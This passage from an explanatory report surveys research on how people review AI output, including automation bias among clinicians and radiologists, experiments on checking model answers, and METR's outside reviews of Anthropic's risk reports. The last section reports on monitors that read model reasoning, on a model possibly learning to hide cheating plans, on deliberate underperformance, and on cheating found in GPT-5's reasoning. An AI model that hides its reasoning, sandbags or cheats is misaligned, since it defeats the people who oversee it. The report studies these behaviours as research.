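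Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians' open-ended answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or contradicted each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The flawed advice also reduced the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%.

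These averages include three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. In a hospital where the model was wrong in 5% of cases, the same drop on those cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, but it would be concentrated in a few patients who might be seriously harmed.

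The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may come from good advice helping the other group rather than bad advice doing harm. Physicians who rejected a flawed recommendation and then made a wrong diagnosis on their own would also have lowered their group's average, but that is not automation bias.

Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduces the problem. It does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent it, which matters for organisations that rely on training to meet their oversight duties. The same team has since tested a different remedy, warning signals attached to each recommendation, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

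Doctors can also gain too little from a model that is usually right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on complex cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

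In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot experiment mainly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Both rates are needed to judge whether review is worthwhile. If rejecting a correct recommendation always led to a wrong decision, and rejecting an incorrect one always led to a right decision, review by these participants would reduce errors only when the AI was wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

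### Wrong marks and missing marks on mammograms

Several such experiments have tested radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early one, in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for 12 of the 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

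The "AI" was simulated and made far more mistakes than a real screening tool would, so these figures do not predict what happens in a clinic. They do show that expertise reduces the effect without removing it.

An AI tool can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme as they examined mammograms with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the 60 test cases included 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

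For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer. Auditors face the same difficulty when an AI-drafted list leaves out a risk, but here the researchers could measure it. The study had only ten readers, though, and AI errors were much more common than in ordinary screening.

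Radiologists sometimes overrule AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after either an AI system or another radiologist had read them. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. This was mostly because the radiologists were more willing to dismiss false alarms from the AI than from another radiologist. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine.

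The rates in this paragraph are calculated from the published results, with AI and human first readers combined. There were 1,760 reviews, counting each breast separately. The first reader was wrong in 446 of them, and the second reader corrected 213 of those errors (48%). Second readers also overturned 68 of 1,314 correct readings (5%). Review therefore reduced the error rate from 25% to 17%. Second readers corrected 49% of false alarms and 38% of missed cancers.

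Even so, the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (81%) than when a radiologist did (85%). The AI raised more false alarms, and the extra scrutiny did not make up for them. Clinicians are also not always more suspicious of machines. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about as much under either label.

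### The Swedish screening trial

A trial in Sweden had a much better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden.

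In screening with AI, the software first sorted the mammograms by risk. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* reports that the software, *Transpara*, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, and that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate risk and two read those with a high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to inspect.

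Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were "interval cancers", which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the false-alarm rate was the same. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

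AI may have prevented less harm than the higher detection rate suggests. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening anyway, and some might never have caused illness. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated.

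It is still good evidence that radiologists can work well with AI, and results from ordinary practice also suggest they can. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it.

### Why the experiments and the trial differ

The two kinds of result are compatible because an AI tool can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose a tool marks 85 of 100 cancers, and radiologists using it find 88% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the other 15, the same share as in the eye-tracking experiment. They find about 81 cancers in total. If they would have found 74 without AI, the tool has helped overall. The Swedish trial compared the totals and did not report how often radiologists made a mistake by following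 the AI.

The AI's error rate therefore matters a great deal. Half of the AI's answers in the heart-sound study were wrong, and one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial received wrong advice on half of the cases. The Swedish radiologists used a commercial tool that earlier studies had validated, and *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies a single version, 1.7.0. Following a stable and accurate tool is usually right. The Swedish trial does not show what the radiologists would have done if the software had begun to fail.

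Their specialist training probably helped, since they could judge a marked area for themselves. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the readers Taib and colleagues tested were also experienced specialists.

The workflow may matter more. In Sweden, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. The examinations most likely to show cancer got a second reader, and the 44% saving came from people spending less time on the rest. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, a radiologist had to check every AI reading, including many false alarms, and accuracy fell. A hospital that buys a similar tool and adds a reviewer cannot assume it will get the Swedish results.

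Sánchez suggests that marks on mammograms are also easier to check than written diagnoses, though no trial has tested this directly. A mark directs a radiologist to one spot, which takes little time to inspect, while checking a written diagnosis can require nearly as much reasoning as reaching it independently. That might explain why AI has helped more with mammograms than with complex written cases. The explanation works less well for cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, because a radiologist has to search the whole image to find them.

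Years of working with a good tool could also make reviewers less able to manage without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could account for some or all of the decline.

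## Experiments on checking written model output

The reasons given in a written assessment might help a reviewer find its mistakes or persuade the reviewer to accept them. Several recent experiments have examined how people check written model output, but few used actual risk assessments.

### The same average, with fewer errors corrected

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online workers on 3,957 questions with known answers. Participants judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe in some questions and whether a model was being deceptive in others. Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, led the work, with co-authors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

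Some participants worked alone. Others saw three possible answers, in random order, from the AI model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. A third group used Google's Gemini, which divided each question into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people working alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's help. These figures suggest that the assistants made little difference, but the results look quite different when split by whether the AI was right. Sonnet on its own was right on 65.3% of the questions:

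| | Accuracy where Sonnet was right | Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

The figures in the first column follow from the others and from the 7.3-point rise that Shi and colleagues report. The weighted-average formula from the first section shows how the two changes cancel out:

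people alone = 65.3% × 76.2% + 34.7% × 36.7% = 62.5%

people with suggestions = 65.3% × 83.5% + 34.7% × 20.6% = 61.7%

In 1,000 questions, people with Sonnet's suggestions would get about 48 more right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer right where it was wrong. Gemini's help also reduced accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose.

The loss would be harder to notice with a more accurate model. If Sonnet had been right 95% of the time and people had otherwise behaved the same, its suggestions would have raised their overall accuracy from 74% to 80%. A manager would probably call that a success, although people would still correct far fewer of the model's errors and be much less accurate than the model alone.

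For people who saw the AI's answers, the figures for questions that the AI got wrong are close to catch rates but not identical, because on questions with several options a person could reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. People working alone never saw an AI answer, so their 36.7% is the share of those questions that they answered correctly.

Offering alternative answers did not reliably lead participants to the right one. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other two suggestions was right, participants who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have had the more convincing rationale.

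Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts of a question to people, but on one set of factual questions it filled in 96% of the parts, so participants mostly checked what it had filled in.

The questions about agents' plans most resemble a risk assessment, because participants had to decide whether a plan was hazardous. Working alone, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions. Sonnet's suggestions did make them better at recognising safe plans, but wrongly approving a dangerous plan is usually the more serious mistake.

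Shi and colleagues cannot show from their records that they assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the participants could explain part of these results. The effects also varied widely by task. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but fell by 26 points on a set of factual questions when people used suggestions that Sonnet had made without a search engine.

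Comparisons of people working with and without AI help are easy to get wrong. On one task, the researchers initially had about seven answers per question from people working alone and only three from people with help. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the assistants looked worse than they were. On another task, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of their formatting, which made Gemini's help look better. The researchers corrected both problems.

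The study also gives a reason to keep people involved. On 12.7% of all questions, participants working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would give an accuracy of 78%. People's errors also overlapped less with the models' errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other. A human reviewer can therefore catch errors that a second model might miss, but loses much of that advantage by adopting the first model's answer.

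### Reasons, evidence and citations

Explanations seem to make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants accepted correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations were still useful because they increased acceptance of correct advice without clearly increasing acceptance of wrong advice.

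People may be less likely to follow an AI's advice when they look at the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants agreed with the AI's advice in 50% of cases when they said they had used the evidence, and in 64% when they had not. When they did not use the evidence, they most often relied on the AI's explanation. Participants may have turned to the evidence when they already had doubts, so the difference does not prove that reading it reduces agreement. Lower agreement is an improvement only if the AI was wrong.

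People's trust in the AI may affect how they judge its advice and what they check. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more, and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement between participants. Some participants judged the AI's trustworthiness by whether its verdict matched the evidence. This is a sensible test, but it requires them to read the evidence first.

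*EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to the review of a finished assessment. Experts checked an AI system's evaluations of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong evaluations and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 51% of false positives, in which the AI reported something that was not in the video, and 40% of false negatives, in which it missed something that was in the video. Radiologists and auditors have similar trouble with omissions.

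The experts did not always act on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. Some may not have revised because their own rating was already correct. Even so, a log of only changed ratings would miss many of the errors these reviewers noticed.

AI help worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can enter a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, but the person suing must still meet certain requirements, such as showing that the defendant agreed to the debt. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the court documents were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it. They were also 24% to 34% faster, depending on the requirement.

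One likely reason is that the answer to each question was somewhere in the file, and a citation took the reviewer to it. A reviewer can check parts of a risk assessment the same way, such as by opening an inspection report to see whether a building's drains passed, but no citation can settle whether the remaining flood risk is acceptable. Reviewers could also have caught a smaller share of the errors even though their overall accuracy rose, as happened with Gemini's help in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

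Expertise helps people resist plausible but faulty work, but it slows them down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less of the test.

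### Choices with more than one defensible answer

All these experiments measured mistakes. A written risk assessment also depends on choices that are not clearly right or wrong, such as whether to estimate a flood risk from 20 years of records or 50. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested who makes such choices when an expert works with an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), which introduces the study, notes that people usually assume experts still make the decisions that matter.

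The researchers asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had experience in causal inference, the statistical methods for working out whether one thing caused another. They spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which each analyst had to make four decisions. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. Both options were defensible. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and its instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option.

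They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50%, so the agent did not determine all of these choices. Suppose the agent settles a share *s* of the decisions, and the analysts make the rest as they would have without it. Half of the unaffected decisions will match the coin flip by luck, so the agreement rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

With agreement at 86%, *s* is 72%. That matches the effect of 72 percentage points that Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated.

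Many analysts had probably not formed an opinion before the agent gave one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

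The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent favoured a recommendation, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make it, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The four earlier decisions may have mattered more. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

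According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. An organisation could reasonably accept some deference to the agent in exchange for far fewer seriously flawed analyses.

The experiment also exaggerates an agent's usual influence, because hidden instructions directed the agent to argue for one side. The experiment used a single task with artificial data. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. The analysts produced their analysis with the agent, whereas a reviewer normally receives a finished report and may be more detached from it.

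An agent can have consistent preferences even without hidden instructions. In 123 runs without them, the agent chose the same combination of options 91% of the time. In *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Heil (2026) discusses an essay by Nicolai Foss about what this means for organisations. If three departments use the same agent and recommend the same investment, their agreement may come from shared assumptions. Foss therefore distinguishes several human approvals from several independent evaluations. Three people may sign an AI-written risk assessment that contains only one judgement about which data to use.

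### What a written justification can prove

Rules on human review often rely on written reasons. The British data protection regulator expects organisations to record why a reviewer overrode an AI system, and Kentucky's judges had to give a reason when they departed from a recommendation. The Anthropic study suggests that such reasons are weak evidence of independent judgement.

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reader of the justifications would have seen little sign that coin flips had settled most of the choices.

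This does not mean that the analysts were dishonest. Someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it when asked for a reason, and has no particular need to say where it came from. But someone who went along with the agent without thinking can write the same sentence, so the text alone does not show which of them wrote it.

A justification is more informative if it contains something the AI did not supply. A child protection worker in Allegheny County might write that a family's score was too low because the county had already investigated the family three times. An auditor could check that reason against the records and see that it came from the worker. A reviewer could also test an alternative and include the result. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under different choices. For the flood assessment, the reviewer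 could calculate the risk from 20 and 50 years of records and report both results.

To recognise such additions, an auditor needs the AI's original draft and ideally the whole exchange with the reviewer. If an organisation keeps only the final report and a paragraph of reasons, which the reviewer could have asked the AI to write, an auditor can't tell which arguments came from the AI.

### Discrimination across many cases

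Some faults, such as discrimination, are hard to see in any single assessment, however carefully someone reads it. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment on discrimination in hiring and lending. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions using AI recommendations. Some received them from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

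The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Fair advice reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own preferences still had some influence.

Suppose a system recommends loans for 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 equally creditworthy women. Even a good bank clerk reviewing the file of one of the 55 refused women could miss the disparity, because the file may contain a plausible reason for refusal, such as a short employment history. The clerk would have to notice that men with similar histories usually got a loan. Someone who compares the totals could find the disparity in minutes, provided the bank records the applicants' sex.

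The professionals received recommendations about candidates, so their task was closer to reviewing a score than a written report. Written reasons could make this kind of fault harder to find, because a reviewer who sees a plausible reason for every refusal may have less cause to ask whether the same reason counted against everyone.

### When reviewers correct a supposed AI more

Reviewers do not always defer to model output. In an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, education experts graded student work with the help of recommended grades. The researchers gave two groups the same recommendations but told one group that they came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader.

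Parker (2026) writes in *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news report on the experiment, that when a recommended grade was harsher than the one the experts would have given, they raised it more if they thought an AI had recommended it. Parker reports that the gap the researchers measured was 22% larger when the grade was labeled as coming from an AI. If that figure applies to the correction itself, an expert who would add 5 points to a human's harsh grade would add about 6 to the same grade from an AI.

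The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label caused the difference. The experiment cannot show which group graded better, because a harsh grade may be fair or unfair. But identical recommendations for the same work should be corrected by the same amount, so at least one group must have corrected by the wrong amount.

Reviewers can move a risk rating up or down, as they can a grade, and in both cases they may not know the right answer. If the grading result carries over, reviewers might soften an AI's severe risk ratings more than a colleague's. That would help people the AI had rated too severely, but would leave others exposed to harm where the severe rating was right. Reviewers of risk assessments may behave differently, since a teacher who raises a grade seldom has to fear that somebody will get hurt.

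Overconfidence can also lead people to underuse AI. A researcher told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that overconfidence seemed to be the main reason people used an AI tool poorly in a fact-checking experiment. The same researcher found that radiologists also gave AI too little weight, but mostly because they neglected the information it provided.

The results may be mixed because people resist AI more in work where they already have firm standards. Experienced graders know what they think an essay deserves, and the auditors who discounted AI evidence had a client's figure to start from. The analysts in the Anthropic study faced an unfamiliar subject and often heard the agent's view before forming their own. This explanation is incomplete, since many analysts who had already taken a position abandoned it. The analysts could discuss the choice with an agent that kept arguing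 its case, whereas the graders had only a recommended grade.

### Social workers checking AI-written notes

Social workers in Britain already review AI-written text. Many councils have introduced tools that transcribe conversations with clients and draft case notes or assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers about these tools for a study it published in 2026.

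Reviewers spent anywhere from a few minutes to about an hour checking. Some had found serious errors. In one case, an AI summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. Such an error could affect how other professionals treat the client for years, because later assessments often draw on earlier notes.

This evidence is closer to real risk assessment than most of the experiments, but it doesn't show what share of errors the social workers caught, because they could describe only the ones they had noticed. A worker who checks for three minutes and finds nothing may have received a perfect draft or missed several mistakes. Differences in checking time don't show the share either, because a short note about a routine visit needs less checking than an assessment of a child's safety.

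Social workers were usually present at the conversation, so unlike most reviewers, they can recognise an invented statement without looking it up. This advantage shrinks if they check the draft days later, and a manager who approves the assessment never had it. Omissions are harder to notice than inventions, because the worker has to remember what the client said without a prompt from the text.

### When errors become rare

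The AI systems in these experiments were often wrong, partly by design. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which their screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several otherwise suitable tasks because models were too good at them. On one of these, detecting hidden malicious code, the model was right 95.8% of the time.

Current models make fewer mistakes than earlier ones on many kinds of office work. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated workdays and checks the results in detail. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 93.7% of the checks on one set of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 89.3%. People working on the same tasks with an AI assistant passed 58.7%, though their assistant was weaker and could not open documents. These results suggest that an error rate of one in three is no longer typical of the best models, although they don't measure the accuracy of risk assessments.

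A catch rate measured with an older model may not hold for a newer one, whose remaining mistakes could be subtler. The Anthropic result depends less on the model's accuracy because neither option was an error, but a better model could be even more persuasive about such choices.

Rarer errors are probably harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People seem to stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Reading a report is different from scanning an image, but a reviewer who has approved many sound reports in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

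Accurate systems also make it harder for reviewers to learn. If 2% of reports are wrong, someone who reviews ten a day will see about one wrong report a week, and will usually get no feedback after missing it. Heil describes how Foss uses a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves people responsible for unusual problems while taking away the routine work that would prepare them.

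A lower catch rate does not necessarily make the final results worse, because a more accurate system makes fewer errors. The organisation can be better off even though its reviewers contribute much less.

Review could add errors overall, rather than make that small contribution, if reviewers override too many correct assessments. When 2% of assessments are wrong, review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong assessment as a correct one. The experts in *EduPanel* were only 4.4 times as likely to disagree with a wrong evaluation as with a correct one. Suppose they had reversed every evaluation they disagreed with, and each evaluation had only two possible answers. Their review would then have reduced errors only where the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

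Rare errors also make a reviewer's performance slow to measure. The person who reads ten reports a day would need about 200 working days to meet 40 wrong ones, even if someone could identify them all afterwards. An organisation could plant errors to get an answer sooner, but planting many would make errors more common than usual. Reviewers might then be more alert than in ordinary work, and the measured catch rate would be too high.

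## AI developers' risk reports and their outside reviewers

Some leading AI companies publish reports in which they argue that the risks of their own models are acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several since 2025 under a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed some of these reports and published its disagreements.

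Anthropic uses these reports to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or automating AI development. A reviewer has to judge the evidence and reasoning behind these assessments, because there is no long record of outcomes to compare them with, as there was when researchers studied bail decisions.

### What the models do and what people check

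AI may not have written these reports. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. The introduction presents this as the company's own argument and doesn't indicate whether a model drafted any of the report. METR's review, which describes the evidence and revisions at length, doesn't mention AI drafting either.

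Models produced some of the evidence, however. An automated auditor tested Claude's behaviour, and an AI judge summarised the results. Other automated tools monitored how Anthropic's staff used Claude for programming. Such tools can read far more transcripts than people can, but if they miss a dangerous one, a person may never see it.

Anthropic had some evidence that its auditing methods worked, because human and AI auditors had found faults that researchers deliberately trained into models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave this evidence limited weight because the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. Auditors who find such faults may still miss rare or subtle ones.

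METR also asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring tools. Anthropic supplied evidence, but METR did not test the tools itself, because the examples of bad behaviour it had collected didn't match the kinds the tools were meant to detect. In March 2026, METR reported minor misbehaviour by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, that Anthropic had missed in its assessment of the model.

In August 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the company's draft assessment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment.

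Claude's review did contain criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a concern about whether training had made the company's alignment tests less informative. A model with that much access might also find a contradictory message that a person would never have time to look for. But Anthropic was trying to establish whether its models, including Mythos 5, were trustworthy, and if they weren't, Claude's review would be unreliable too.

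Outside reviewers also use AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

### Ten weeks of questions

Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, and METR completed its review almost ten weeks later. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and read unpublished test data. It also received a draft review of the same report by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team.

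METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company had not penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Monitoring tools read that reasoning, and a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat may learn to cheat without writing them down.

Anthropic first replied that any training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Someone checking the draft line by line would probably have missed this error, because the evidence was not in it.

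METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so that it could compare their accounts, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from another.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had resolved many of the original issues, although some of the final 12 were new. These figures show that the review changed the report, but not what share of the draft's faults it caught, because nobody knows how many there were.

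METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to act on bad goals without reasoning about them in writing, which would make Anthropic's tests less reassuring than the company claimed.

### The right conclusion with too little evidence

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests to measure its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

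METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems with the survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely", although 40% is far too high to support a conclusion of "very low" risk.

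METR thought the survey's wording might also anchor employees to a low estimate. The survey was described to employees as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level of capability, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

Five employees initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the higher answers can also bias a survey, because mistakes that made other answers too low go uncorrected.

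One of the five participants never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction.

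METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based that agreement on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR could record both judgements because it rated the reasoning, the information and its agreement with each claim separately.

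Anthropic planned to clarify that one employee had not answered directly. METR therefore prepared an updated review that dropped that objection and a minor one. The correction would make the description of the survey accurate but would not make the survey stronger evidence, and the updated review still called the evidence inadequate. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely" (a chance below 1%).

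### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026), as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic also wrote in the public version that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

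METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. "Less than two" was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt Anthropic had expressed privately. A reviewer with only the public version could not have discovered that doubt.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date assessed. An early warning is much less useful if the outside check arrives that late, particularly when the concern is how quickly models are improving.

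The review was part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the investigation for eleven weeks. The team held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

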